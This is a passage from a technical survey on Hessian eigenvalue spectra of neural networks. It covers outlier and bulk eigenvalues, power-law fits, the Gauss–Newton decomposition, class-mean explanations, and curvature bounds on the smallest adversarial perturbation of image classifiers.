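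They also measured a network trained on CIFAR-100, finding 15 eigenvalues at a time and removing those before searching for the next 15. The eigenvalues at ranks 1, 16 and 31 were 442, 83.9 and 24.1. Lack of memory stopped them at 45 eigenvalues, fewer than half of the 99 outliers they expected for 100 classes.

### What depends on the data

Networks trained on more classes usually have more outliers, but networks trained without classes can have them too. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) repeated the early experiments with Gaussian clouds, then trained similar networks to predict a number from d random inputs. These networks had about d outliers. Arjevani also found further clusters of small positive eigenvalues between the outliers and zero, which the description "a bulk and some outliers" leaves out.

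Too little data cannot fully explain the near-zero bulk. Papyan attributes much of it to having 28 million weights but only 50,000 training images, since a small dataset leaves many directions in weight space unconstrained. But in Arjevani's networks, a large bulk near zero remained when the examples far outnumbered the weights, and also in the average over the whole distribution from which the examples came, so collecting more data would not remove the flat directions in those networks.

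### Language models with up to 120 billion weights

Measurements on large language models are recent and rough. Granziol's two runs used a 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a larger one. Curvature ranged from −82,222 to 21,408 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and from −72,160 to 23,686 on news text. In both runs the most extreme curvature was negative.

The weights attached to these ten positions give a rough count of the large eigenvalues. The positions away from zero hold about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total weight on WikiText and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ on news. Multiplying these fractions by 70 billion gives about 50 and 26 eigenvalues. Both counts are far below the number of classes, which for a language model is the tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). But they include only eigenvalues in the thousands or above, because ten positions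 cannot separate smaller outliers from the bulk. Each run also used only one random vector.

Granziol and Juarev were the first to estimate the Hessian spectral density of a model with more than 100 billion weights, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion. Its Hessian also has very large negative eigenvalues. They interpret this as a sign that the model has not memorised the text, because the loss would still fall steeply along some directions.

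That reading fits the result for the 12-billion-weight Pythia, whose negative eigenvalues disappeared on a larger sample of its training text. On Wikipedia text, which Granziol treats as outside the training data, a larger sample made all the eigenvalues smaller, but the large negative ones remained. Another explanation is that companies train released models further for conversation or reasoning, so the last stages of training may not lower the loss on plain text.

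The estimate for the 120-billion-weight model comes from only ten Lanczos steps, run on 64-token sequences from one dataset, without correction for the gradual loss of perpendicularity between the Lanczos vectors. Granziol and Juarev lacked the resources to vary the amount of data and call the plot only indicative.

The step size may also have been too small for the 120-billion-weight model. Granziol and Juarev shifted the weights by a total length of 10⁻⁴, which moves a typical weight in a model of that size by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers around 0.01 are about 10⁻⁹ apart, so most weights of that size would not have moved. In Pythia-160M, where the same step produced clear outliers, a typical weight moves by 8 × 10⁻⁹, which is large enough to change its 32-bit value. They report that the spectrum of a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia was fairly consistent for steps from 10⁻⁴ to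 10⁻³, and suggest that curvature becomes more stable with scale. Two model sizes are too few to establish this, and results from them don't show how rounding affects a model with 120 billion weights.

Large negative eigenvalues complicate a defence that flattens the top eigendirections. Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which was negative in both runs on the 70-billion-weight model. Anyone designing such a defence would have to decide whether these directions count as sharp, since the loss curves strongly along them, but downwards.

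### Separate outliers or a power law

Some researchers reject the division into outliers and bulk. In *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) report that the eigenvalues of well-trained image classifiers and language models follow a power law. Each eigenvalue is proportional to its rank raised to some negative power, so the values decline smoothly, with no natural cutoff between outliers and bulk. They found that during training this structure predicted how well a language model would do on unseen text, whereas the usual sharpness measures were nearly useless.

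*On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, reports that the top 1,000 to 6,000 eigenvalues are roughly proportional to one divided by their rank, though about ten of the largest deviate slightly. This power law does not hold for untrained networks or for networks with too few weights for their data.

Much of the evidence for outliers is compatible with this law. If ten million eigenvalues equal 100 divided by their rank, more than 99.99% of them are at most 1% of the largest, and only 99 are above that level. A histogram would show a tall spike near zero and a few isolated marks to the right, much as many people would draw a bulk with outliers. The ResNet-50 measurement is also ambiguous. With 512 images, the nine largest eigenvalues stay within about 50% of 522 divided by their rank, so they could be nine outliers or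 the first nine terms of a power law. The tenth eigenvalue would help to decide, since the law predicts about 52, but ten Lanczos steps cannot supply it.

In a power-law fit to thousands of eigenvalues, the first ten make up at most 1% of the points, so a large gap after them would barely affect the fit. The law also does not explain why the number of outliers followed the number of classes in Papyan's networks. The CIFAR-100 figures from Vigna and Bontemps fit badly too, since the eigenvalues fell by a factor of 3.5 between ranks 16 and 31, while 1/rank falls by a factor of 1.9.

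Both descriptions can be partly right, since a few outliers may lie above a bulk whose upper edge falls off as a power law. After setting aside the Gauss–Newton term, Papyan found a power law in the rest of the Hessian, with a density proportional to λ^(−2.7) in one estimate and λ^(−2.2) in a more careful one, where λ is the size of the eigenvalue. The visibility of the gap between the outliers and the bulk would then depend on the network, and batch normalisation could be one of the things that closes it.

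The number of directions a defence has to flatten depends more on whether a gap separates the outliers from the bulk than on what the spectrum is called. If flattening some directions leaves the others unchanged, a defence facing a clear gap can lower the largest remaining curvature to the edge of the bulk by flattening only the outliers. If the density instead falls as λ^(−β), the number of eigenvalues above a threshold λ is proportional to λ^(1−β), so lowering the largest remaining curvature by a factor F requires flattening about F^(β−1) directions. Eigenvalues proportional to one divided by their rank correspond to β = 2. The table extends each law to the top eigenvalue, beyond the range Papyan fitted.

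| Shape of the spectrum | Directions for a 10-fold cut | 100-fold cut | 1,000-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine outliers, each over 1,000 times the edge of the bulk | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Power law, β = 2 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Power law, β = 2.2 | about 15 | about 250 | about 4,000 |
| Power law, β = 2.7 | about 50 | about 2,500 | about 126,000 |

The dispute hardly matters for a tenfold cut in curvature unless β is well above 2, but it determines whether the method is practical for a thousandfold cut. Finding 999 directions with 128 rounds of subspace iteration takes about 128,000 Hessian-vector products, and the defence has to repeat at least some of this work as the weights change. Tang and colleagues nevertheless derive a robust low-dimensional subspace from their power law, so a smooth spectrum need not rule out a targeted defence. However, a smooth spectrum gives no natural point at which to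 stop adding directions, and each further reduction in curvature requires more directions than the last.

### How much of the curvature the bulk holds

Under a power law, as in the earlier example with five outliers, the bulk makes up a much larger share of the plain sum of the eigenvalues than of the sum of their squares. If ten million eigenvalues are proportional to one divided by their rank, the top ten hold 94% of the sum of squares but only about 18% of the plain sum, and it takes about the top 2,400 to reach half of the plain sum.

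Few direct measurements of the bulk's share exist. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the bulk held almost half of the summed absolute eigenvalues in a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation. Outliers were largest in this kind of network, so the bulk's share could be higher with batch normalisation. Negative eigenvalues accounted for about 12% of the sum of squared eigenvalues on CIFAR-10 and 41% in the ResNet-18 on ImageNet. A defence that penalises only large positive curvature would miss the negative part.

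The ResNet-50 result is far more extreme but less reliable. The eight outliers in the main run add up to 2,306. If every other eigenvalue equalled the reported median of 0.0134, the bulk would add up to about 316,000, or more than 99% of the sum of all eigenvalues, but only about 0.3% of the sum of their squares. However, because there are 23.6 million eigenvalues, an error of 0.01 in the median would change the bulk's total by 236,000.

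The median may also be too high. With ten classes, each image adds at most nine non-zero eigenvalues to the Gauss–Newton term, so 128 images can account for at most 1,152 of the 23.6 million eigenvalues. Nearly all of the bulk must therefore come from the rest of the Hessian. In the network where Papyan examined that part most closely, its spectrum was almost symmetric about zero, which would put the median near zero. If the same holds for the ResNet-50, the positive and negative eigenvalues in its bulk largely cancel, and 0.0134 greatly overstates the bulk's share of the plain sum.

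## Why the large eigenvalues are few

A classifier's loss can curve because the function that turns output scores into a loss is curved, and because the scores may change nonlinearly with the weights or the input. Separating these two sources explains much of why the large eigenvalues are few, though the explanation is firmer for inputs than for weights.

### Splitting the Hessian with the chain rule

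Let z be the vector of logits, one for each of C classes. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix whose k-th row is the gradient of zₖ with respect to the weights or the pixels. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p, and the usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the right class's probability. If y is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, the derivative of the loss with respect to zₖ is pₖ − yₖ, and the chain rule gives the gradient Jᵀ(p − y). Both factors can change with the weights or pixels, so differentiating again produces two terms:

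H = JᵀAJ + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ, with A = diag(p) − ppᵀ

JᵀAJ is the Gauss–Newton term. We can call the sum the network-curvature term because it is zero when the logits are linear in the variables.

The matrix A is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits. For three classes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its rows are (0.21, −0.14, −0.07), (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02) and (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09). Each row sums to zero because raising all the logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. One eigenvalue is therefore zero, and the others are about 0.33 and 0.13. A never has negative eigenvalues, so the Gauss–Newton term has none either.

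For this loss, the Gauss–Newton term equals the Fisher information matrix if the labels in the Fisher matrix are drawn from the model's own probabilities, because averaging (p − y)(p − y)ᵀ over such labels gives exactly A. *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) explains that the network-curvature term drops out because p − y averages to zero over these labels. If the Fisher matrix uses the true labels instead, it generally differs from the Gauss–Newton term.

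Papyan found that the network-curvature term was never negligible in trained classifiers, although researchers often ignore it because it vanishes once a network fits every label perfectly. A likely reason is that the Gauss–Newton term vanishes too under cross-entropy. If the right class has probability 1 − δ, both p − y and A are roughly proportional to δ, so the two terms shrink together. Under squared error, A is the identity matrix and only the network-curvature term shrinks.

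Singh and Hofmann's *Closed form of the Hessian Spectrum for some Neural Networks* solves a case small enough to show both terms of the Hessian. The network multiplies a number x by m weights and combines the results using m more. Under squared error, its Gauss–Newton term has one non-zero eigenvalue. Its network-curvature term has m eigenvalues of c and m of −c, where c is the average of x times the error. The sum of the two terms has m − 1 eigenvalues at c, m − 1 at −c, and two outliers. When training removes the error, the bulk goes to zero and one outlier remains, however many weights the network has.

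The bulk is symmetric here because the network-curvature term links only weights in different layers. Dauphin and colleagues show that within a layer this term depends entirely on the second derivative of the activation function, which for ReLU is zero almost everywhere. In a plain ReLU network the term's diagonal is therefore zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. This fits the nearly symmetric bulk that Papyan measured, although the argument does not strictly apply to those networks because they also had batch normalisation.

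### Why classes produce outliers in weight space

For a single example, the Gauss–Newton term has at most C − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, because A does. But the weight-space Hessian is an average over the dataset, and *Model-centric Data Manifold* (Grementieri and Fioresi, 2021) points out that the rank of such an average can reach C − 1 times the number of examples, which is 450,000 for CIFAR-10. For there to be only about ten outliers, the gradients of different images must also point in similar directions.

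Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, found that the largest eigenvalues have a three-level hierarchical structure. For a picture of a cat, one can compute the gradient it would have if its label were "dog", then "ship", and so on through all ten classes. The Gauss–Newton term is the average of the outer products of these gradients, weighted by the probability that the network gives to each label. Each gradient is therefore identified by two classes, the image's true class and the hypothetical one.

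In trained networks, gradients from the same pair of classes lie close together, and pairs with the same true class cluster around a common mean, except pairs in which both classes are the same, whose gradients are close to zero. The ten class means are long and far apart. Because the Gauss–Newton term averages outer products without subtracting the mean, each long mean can produce a large eigenvalue.

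*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) extended this account to the smaller eigenvalues. With ten classes, the differences between pairs that share a true class add about 80 eigenvalues, which may form a separate small bulk. The scatter of individual images around their pair's mean produces the main bulk of the Gauss–Newton term. The network-curvature term produces most of the full Hessian's bulk.

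The clusters take time to form. On ImageNet, the pairs initially grouped by hypothetical class, then switched to grouping by true class after about 10 passes through the data in a VGG16 and 18 in a ResNet-50.

Ten classes should give ten outliers or nine, depending on how similar the classes' features (the signals entering the last layer) are. The eigenvalues for the last layer's weights are easy to calculate if all images of a class produce the same features, any two classes' features have cosine similarity a, and the network is equally confident on every class and spreads the leftover probability evenly. The class means then give nine eigenvalues proportional to 1 + a/9 and one proportional to 1 − a. At a = 0.5 the tenth eigenvalue is about half as large as the others, and at a = 0.9 it is less than a tenth as large and could fall within the bulk.

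The weak direction in this calculation is the mean over all classes. This agrees with Vigna and Bontemps, who expected nine clear outliers and a weaker tenth along the global mean. In Papyan's general pattern, which also covers features and other matrices, the global mean instead gives the largest outlier.

A theoretical model also links the outliers to class means. *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (2024) analyses a deep linear network whose input features can take any values. At the best solution, all examples of a class have the same features (neural collapse), and the eigenvectors of each layer's Hessian are built from the class means. The model gives equal non-zero eigenvalues, but measured outliers differ widely in size.

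### How Papyan tested the explanation

Papyan tested whether class means alone could predict the outliers. The dot products between the ten class means form a ten-by-ten matrix, whose eigenvalues, suitably scaled, should be close to the ten largest eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton term. The test covered three architectures trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20 dataset sizes from 10 to 5,000 images per class and the best of 100 learning rates chosen each time. The measured outliers were slightly larger than predicted. They could not have been smaller, because the parts that the prediction omits can only add curvature.

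The other test removed one component at a time and recomputed the spectrum. In a VGG11 trained on MNIST, removing the Gauss–Newton term eliminated the outliers, while removing the network-curvature term shrank the bulk. Papyan then decomposed the Gauss–Newton term of a VGG11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class. Removing the means of the classes eliminated the ten outliers, and removing the scatter of individual images eliminated the main bulk.

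The differences between pairs produced a small bulk, visible only when Papyan plotted the logarithms of the eigenvalues. In the general pattern this bulk lies above the main bulk, but in that network it lay below, so the pairs added no further sharp directions.

These tests show where the outliers sit in the Hessian, but not that outliers require classes. Arjevani's networks without classes also had outliers, about as many as they had inputs. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) considers a two-layer ReLU network with random noise as input and no classes, and derives a low-rank structure for the curvature with respect to the hidden layer's outputs. The class explanation therefore looks like a special case. Outliers can appear whenever the gradients of many examples share a few strong directions, and in a trained classifier the classes supply those directions.

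A defence can compute averages more easily than eigenvectors. Papyan notes that the averaging takes less work than even power iteration. A single backward pass can sum the weighted hypothetical gradients of one image, so all ten class means require about as much computation as one gradient over the dataset. Subspace iteration would need 1,280 Hessian-vector products.

### Inputs: at most nine non-zero eigenvalues

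A ReLU network is linear in the pixels around almost every image, so the network-curvature term is zero there and the Hessian is just JᵀAJ. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and because A has rank at most C − 1, it has at most C − 1 non-zero ones. For ten classes, that is the limit of nine out of 3,072 mentioned earlier.

Yao, Gholami and colleagues proved in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) that the eigenvalues of the input-space Hessian are never negative and that its rank is limited to about the number of classes. Singla, Wallace and colleagues derived the exact formula for this Hessian in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019). For a CIFAR-10 image, the formula requires only the ten logit gradients, so ten backward passes give the entire Hessian. Without the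 formula, this would take 3,072 Hessian-vector products. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, their full decomposition took about 4.2 seconds on one GPU.

Grementieri and Fioresi proved the same limit for the input-space Fisher matrix, and *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks* (2024) restates it. The table compares this limit with the much looser one in weight space.

| Dataset | Pixel values per image | Limit on non-zero input-space eigenvalues, one image | Limit on the rank of the weight-space Gauss–Newton term, full training set |
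|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 9 | 540,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 450,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 99 | 4.95 million |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 999 | about 1.3 billion |

The number of weights also limits the rank in the last column, and for most ImageNet networks it is the tighter limit.

When a prediction is confident, one of these few directions can dominate the others. Suppose the right class has probability 1 − (C − 1)ε and every other class has probability ε. Singla and colleagues show that A then has one eigenvalue of about Cε, C − 2 eigenvalues of about ε, and one eigenvalue of zero. With ten classes, the largest eigenvalue makes up 56% of the sum of A's eigenvalues and 93% of the sum of their squares. With 1,000 classes, it makes up 50% and 99.9%.

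The dominant direction is roughly parallel to the gradient of the loss. If all the leftover probability goes to one other class, A has exactly one non-zero eigenvalue and the two directions are exactly parallel. A defence could then use the gradient as the top input-space eigendirection instead of computing that direction iteratively.

Singla and colleagues tested this indirectly on 1,000 ImageNet images. They computed maps of the pixels that most affected the network's output, with and without the Hessian, and compared them. The maps were similar when the network was confident but could differ considerably when it was not.

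Confidence also reduces the exact curvature. The top eigenvalue is roughly the squared length of the gradient divided by the leftover probability δ. Since the gradient is proportional to δ, the curvature is too. In one of Yao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the largest input-space eigenvalue was 2.7 on the training data, which the network classified perfectly, and 201 on the test data. Low exact curvature at an image may therefore mean only that the network is confident about it.

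### Smooth activations and finite steps

The limit of nine no longer applies if the activation function is smooth. Softplus, for example, is a rounded version of ReLU, given by (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)). Its second derivative is βσ(βx)(1 − σ(βx)), where σ is the logistic function. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) uses this derivative to bound each layer's contribution to the input-space Hessian. The derivative peaks at β/4, and the area under it is always 1, so the curvature concentrates in a narrower spike around zero as β grows. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that softplus becomes ReLU as β goes to infinity.

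Each hidden unit near its threshold can add one direction of positive or negative curvature. With thousands of units, all 3,072 eigenvalues may be non-zero, and only measurement can show whether a few still dominate. Singla and colleagues repeated their comparison on a network with smooth sigmoid units and found the same dependence on confidence. This is weak evidence that one direction still dominates, because they compared maps rather than spectra.

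A finite step can also break the limit in a ReLU network, because it can cross the boundaries between linear regions. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) found that the linear regions around inputs are small in normally trained networks with one hidden layer, so an attacker's step may cross several boundaries. Itin points out that, for a fixed set of examples, a small enough step crosses no boundaries, and the estimate then returns to the exact Hessian.

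This helps to interpret finite-difference spectra such as the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted. In a ten-class ReLU network, more than nine clearly non-zero eigenvalues for one image, or any large negative ones, must come from boundary crossings or measurement error. If a spectrum has neither, the softmax alone could account for its sparsity.

### What linear networks reveal about the data

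The rank limits do not determine the size of the top eigenvalue. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derive it for linear networks of any width and depth trained with squared error, keeping only the Gauss–Newton term. To get exact values, they also assume whitened inputs (uncorrelated features with equal variance) and, for deeper networks, balanced layers, whose weight matrices have the same non-zero singular values and aligned singular vectors.

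In a balanced network, the number of non-zero eigenvalues is at most the square of the narrowest layer's width. A four-layer network with 3,072 inputs, hidden layers of 64 units and ten outputs has about 205,000 weights but at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. But if such a network fits ten equally common classes perfectly, the formula gives all 100 the same value. So the theory explains why most eigenvalues are zero, but not why about ten stand out in trained classifiers.

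For a network of L layers that fits its labels perfectly, the largest eigenvalue is

λ_max = L · s^(1/L) · α^(1 − 1/L)

where s measures the spread of the inputs and α is the share of examples in the largest class. With L = 4 and s = 1, ten equal classes give 0.71. If one class makes up half the data, the value rises to 2.38. An unbalanced dataset therefore produces a sharper solution, even though it might seem easier to learn.

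Singh and colleagues checked the formula on 5,000-image subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then dropped the assumptions one at a time. The effect of class share held with ordinary random starting weights and held approximately with a nonlinear tanh activation. With raw rather than whitened images, sharpness no longer varied consistently with the size of the largest class. They describe their predictions as robust in most cases, but this failure matters more than the successes because practitioners rarely whiten images.

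In the two-layer version with whitened inputs, the largest eigenvalue is proportional to the sum of the squared norms of the two weight matrices. An earlier analysis included only the larger squared norm, which Singh and colleagues attribute to its block-diagonal assumption. When the norms are equal, the earlier analysis underestimates the sharpness by half.

### A prediction for language models

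A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so the class explanation, taken literally, predicts tens of thousands of outliers. A vocabulary of 50,000 also gives 2.5 billion pairs of true and hypothetical tokens, more than the number of weights in many models.

The outliers might not form a separate group, though. Papyan's account assumes that classes are equally common, but a few tokens make up much of any text. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. If the token means had similar lengths and pointed in different directions, and the model made errors at similar rates on all tokens, the eigenvalues would fall off in the same way. The class explanation would then produce a power law like the one Tang and colleagues reported, with no gap to mark how many directions a defence should target.

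The closest evidence concerns only the model's output. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) calculated the output Fisher spectrum separately for each context, using the 512 most likely tokens, which held 90% of the probability on average. It predicts the k-th eigenvalue from the k-th largest value of pₐ‖wₐ − w̄‖², where pₐ is a token's probability, wₐ its output vector and w̄ the probability-weighted mean of those vectors. The eigenvalues follow these ranked values across many tokens, and a full-vocabulary calculation reproduced the fit for ranks 2 to 80. These spectra do not show how many outliers remain after averaging over contexts, or what the weight-space Hessian looks like.

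None of the large-model measurements described earlier can test the prediction. Granziol and Juarev ran ten Lanczos steps on the 120-billion-weight model, but finding 50,000 outliers would take at least 50,000 steps. At their speed of 22 seconds per Hessian-vector product on a 32-billion-weight model, 50,000 steps would take about 13 days on eight GPUs. Preventing ghost eigenvalues would also mean storing 50,000 vectors, each as large as the model. A small model trained on individual characters would be a more practical test. Its classes would have very unequal frequencies, and there would be around 100 of them, few enough for existing methods to count the outliers.

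## Curvature in input space and the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted average input-space spectra for two ResNet-18 classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On both datasets a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero.

They then fine-tuned both networks on adversarial examples, with 20 passes through the data for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN. The examples came from DeepFool, an attack that searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The large eigenvalues fell sharply. Fine-tuning an existing network instead of training from scratch helped isolate the effect of the adversarial examples.

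The eigenvalue axis in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' plots reaches 4 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for SVHN, but these values depend on the pixel scale. If the plots use the 0-to-255 scale of the experiments, the same eigenvalues would be about 65,000 times as large on a 0-to-1 scale. A few images may also account for most of the plotted averages, since curvature is low wherever the network is confident.

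The attacks on the CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, also suggest that fine-tuning made the loss more nearly linear:

| Attack | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, a single step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel value by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear, no attack within the same limit could raise it more. Before fine-tuning, 20 smaller steps did far more damage than one large step, because the gradient changed along the way. Afterwards, the difference was only four points.

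Adversarial training also lowers the slope, which accounts for part of the fall in curvature. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial training of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 reduced the average size of the largest eigenvalue from 6,062 to 501, and the average slope (the length of the gradient) from 19.7 to 8.0. Multiplying a loss by a constant scales both quantities equally, so they divided the eigenvalue's size by the gradient's length to get a "normalised curvature". This fell from 271 to 64, a factor of about four, while the raw curvature fell by a factor of twelve.

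Not every adversarially trained network has low curvature. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, found high curvature in small networks trained with PGD on MNIST. They measured the curvature of the difference between two logits rather than of the loss, and took the maximum over the test images rather than the average, so a few extreme images could explain the discrepancy.

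Smaller input gradients also help explain why Xu and Zhang found higher weight-space curvature after adversarial training. They approximate the adversarial loss as the clean loss plus a multiple of the input gradient's length. The Hessian of this approximation with respect to the weights is the clean Hessian plus a non-negative term that grows as the input gradient shrinks.

### Why the gradient points along the top eigenvector

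A defence that penalises sharp directions first has to find them, and the gradient is a candidate that takes little computation. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average cosine similarity between the gradient and the top eigenvector of 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

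The top eigenvector should align somewhat with the gradient, because the main direction of the Gauss–Newton term is roughly parallel to the gradient when the network is confident. The network-curvature term can turn the eigenvector away from that direction.

The rise in the cosine from 0.43 to 0.90 is therefore what one would expect if fine-tuning removed much of the network's own curvature and left mainly that of the loss function. The gradient was less closely aligned with the top eigenvector in the undefended network, where a defence has to start. There, a cosine of 0.43 puts only about 18% of the gradient's squared length along that eigenvector.

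### Curved directions that images share

Earlier work had looked for curvature in the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes from one class to another. If F is the difference between the two classes' logits, the curvature of the boundary along a direction v within it is

κ = vᵀH_F v / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖)

where H_F is the Hessian of F. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, calculated this for two CIFAR-10 networks at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 validation images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, more often with negative than with positive curvature.

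Different images shared many of the curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues found the most curved directions for 100 training images, and the boundary near unseen images also curved strongly along them. The space spanned by the 200 leading shared directions contained 64% of the length of adversarial perturbations in one network and 60% in the other, compared with 25% for random noise. Noise confined to this space also caused many more errors than noise outside it.

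However, a vector with 64% of its length inside a subspace has only 41% of its squared length there. Most of the squared length of the adversarial perturbations therefore lay outside the 200 most curved shared directions, so attacks need not be as concentrated as the curvature is.

Shared directions of curvature help explain universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many different images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) shows that a model with a flat decision boundary guarantees only fairly large universal perturbations, too large to explain how vulnerable real networks are. Adding curvature along shared directions to the model explains more of this vulnerability.

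Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that networks also need these directions to classify ordinary images. They averaged the Hessians at boundary points, took the eigenvectors, and kept only the parts of the test images along the most curved directions. In many cases a fairly small number of directions was enough to determine the network's predictions. Perturbations from standard attacks lay mostly in the same directions. Suppressing a network's response to them should therefore reduce accuracy as well as vulnerability.

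It may also leave the network open to slightly longer perturbations. Jetley and colleagues removed fine detail from ImageNet pictures by shrinking them from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging them again. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 55.8%, and perturbations designed for the original network now changed only 33% of its predictions instead of all of them. Perturbations twice as long changed 77%, and perturbations ten times as long changed 98%, though even these were only about 2% as long as a typical image.

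These experiments do not separate the effect of curvature from that of slope. Jetley and colleagues obtained nearly the same results with directions taken from DeepFool perturbations, which depend only on gradients. The sharply curved directions are evidently also steep, and either property could make the network vulnerable to perturbations along them.

### A bound on the smallest perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues separate the two effects with a theorem. Suppose that a two-class network classifies an image x correctly as long as its loss stays below a threshold t, which is ln 2 for cross-entropy. Let c = t − ℓ(x) be the loss margin, g the gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed positive, with unit eigenvector u. Let r* be the shortest perturbation, in ℓ2 length, that raises the quadratic approximation of the loss to t. Then

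‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

To prove this, write α for the length of r*. The slope can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖α, which happens when r* points along the gradient. The curvature can add at most ½να², which happens when r* points along u. Since r* raises the loss by at least c,

c ≤ gᵀr* + ½ r*ᵀHr* ≤ ‖g‖α + ½να²

Solving this quadratic inequality for α gives the bound.

For the upper bound, try a perturbation of length α along u, with the sign of u chosen so that the slope does not oppose it. It raises the loss by α|gᵀu| + ½να², which reaches c when

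α = (|gᵀu|/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

This perturbation succeeds, so the shortest successful one cannot be longer. The two bounds are equal when |gᵀu| = ‖g‖, which means the gradient lies along the top eigenvector. With ‖g‖ = c = 1 and ν = 4, the lower bound is 0.50. The upper bound is 0.61 at the alignment of 0.43 measured before fine-tuning, and 0.52 at the later alignment of 0.90.

Keeping ‖g‖ = c = 1 and varying the curvature gives:

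| Largest eigenvalue ν | Guaranteed minimum perturbation |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 0 (limit) | 1.00 |

Doubling the guarantee from 0.25 to 0.50 requires a sixfold cut in curvature, and removing all positive curvature raises the guarantee only to c/‖g‖, which is 1 here. Raising it further requires a gentler slope or a larger margin. Halving the slope would double the guarantee from 1 to 2 at ν = 0, but raise it only from 0.25 to 0.27 at ν = 24.

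### What flattening one direction achieves

The bound depends on the largest eigenvalue left after a defence. If the two largest eigenvalues are 24 and 12, flattening only the first direction raises the bound from 0.25 to 0.33, not to 1.

The smallest perturbation can be somewhat longer than the guarantee. Suppose the gradient lies along the first eigenvector and the other eigenvalues are zero. Before flattening, the two bounds coincide and the smallest perturbation has length 0.25. After flattening, an attacker who follows the gradient needs a perturbation of length 1, but a perturbation about 78° away from the gradient, mostly along the second eigenvector, succeeds with a length of 0.40. Testing the defence only along the gradient would therefore overestimate the smallest perturbation by a factor of 2.5.

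A longer tail of eigenvalues makes the problem worse. If the k-th largest eigenvalue is 24/k (24, 12, 8, 6 and so on), a guarantee of 0.50 requires flattening five directions and a guarantee of 0.90 requires 97. At a single image, a ten-class ReLU network has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, but more curved directions can appear over finite steps. The calculation also assumes that flattening some directions leaves the others unchanged, but a real penalty on the weights may change them too.

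### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem is exact for a quadratic loss, but cross-entropy is not quadratic even for the simplest classifier. In a two-class network whose logit difference is linear with slope 1, an image where that difference is 4 lies exactly 4 units from the decision boundary. At the image, the loss, its slope and its curvature are all about 0.018, and the loss margin is 0.675. Both bounds then give 7.8, almost twice the true distance. The guarantee fails because the loss becomes steeper and more curved towards the boundary, as the network's confidence falls.

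Using the logit difference instead of the loss avoids this error. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* restates the theorem this way. The curvature in the linear example is then zero, and the bound gives the correct distance, 4. The logit difference of a real network is not quadratic either, so the result is still an approximation.

The ℓ2 length is another mismatch, since most CIFAR-10 attacks limit the ℓ∞ size. Dividing an ℓ2 guarantee by √3072, or about 55, converts it to an ℓ∞ guarantee. An ℓ2 guarantee of 0.5 becomes an ℓ∞ guarantee of about 0.009, a little over 2/255, even if the network could withstand larger ℓ∞ changes.

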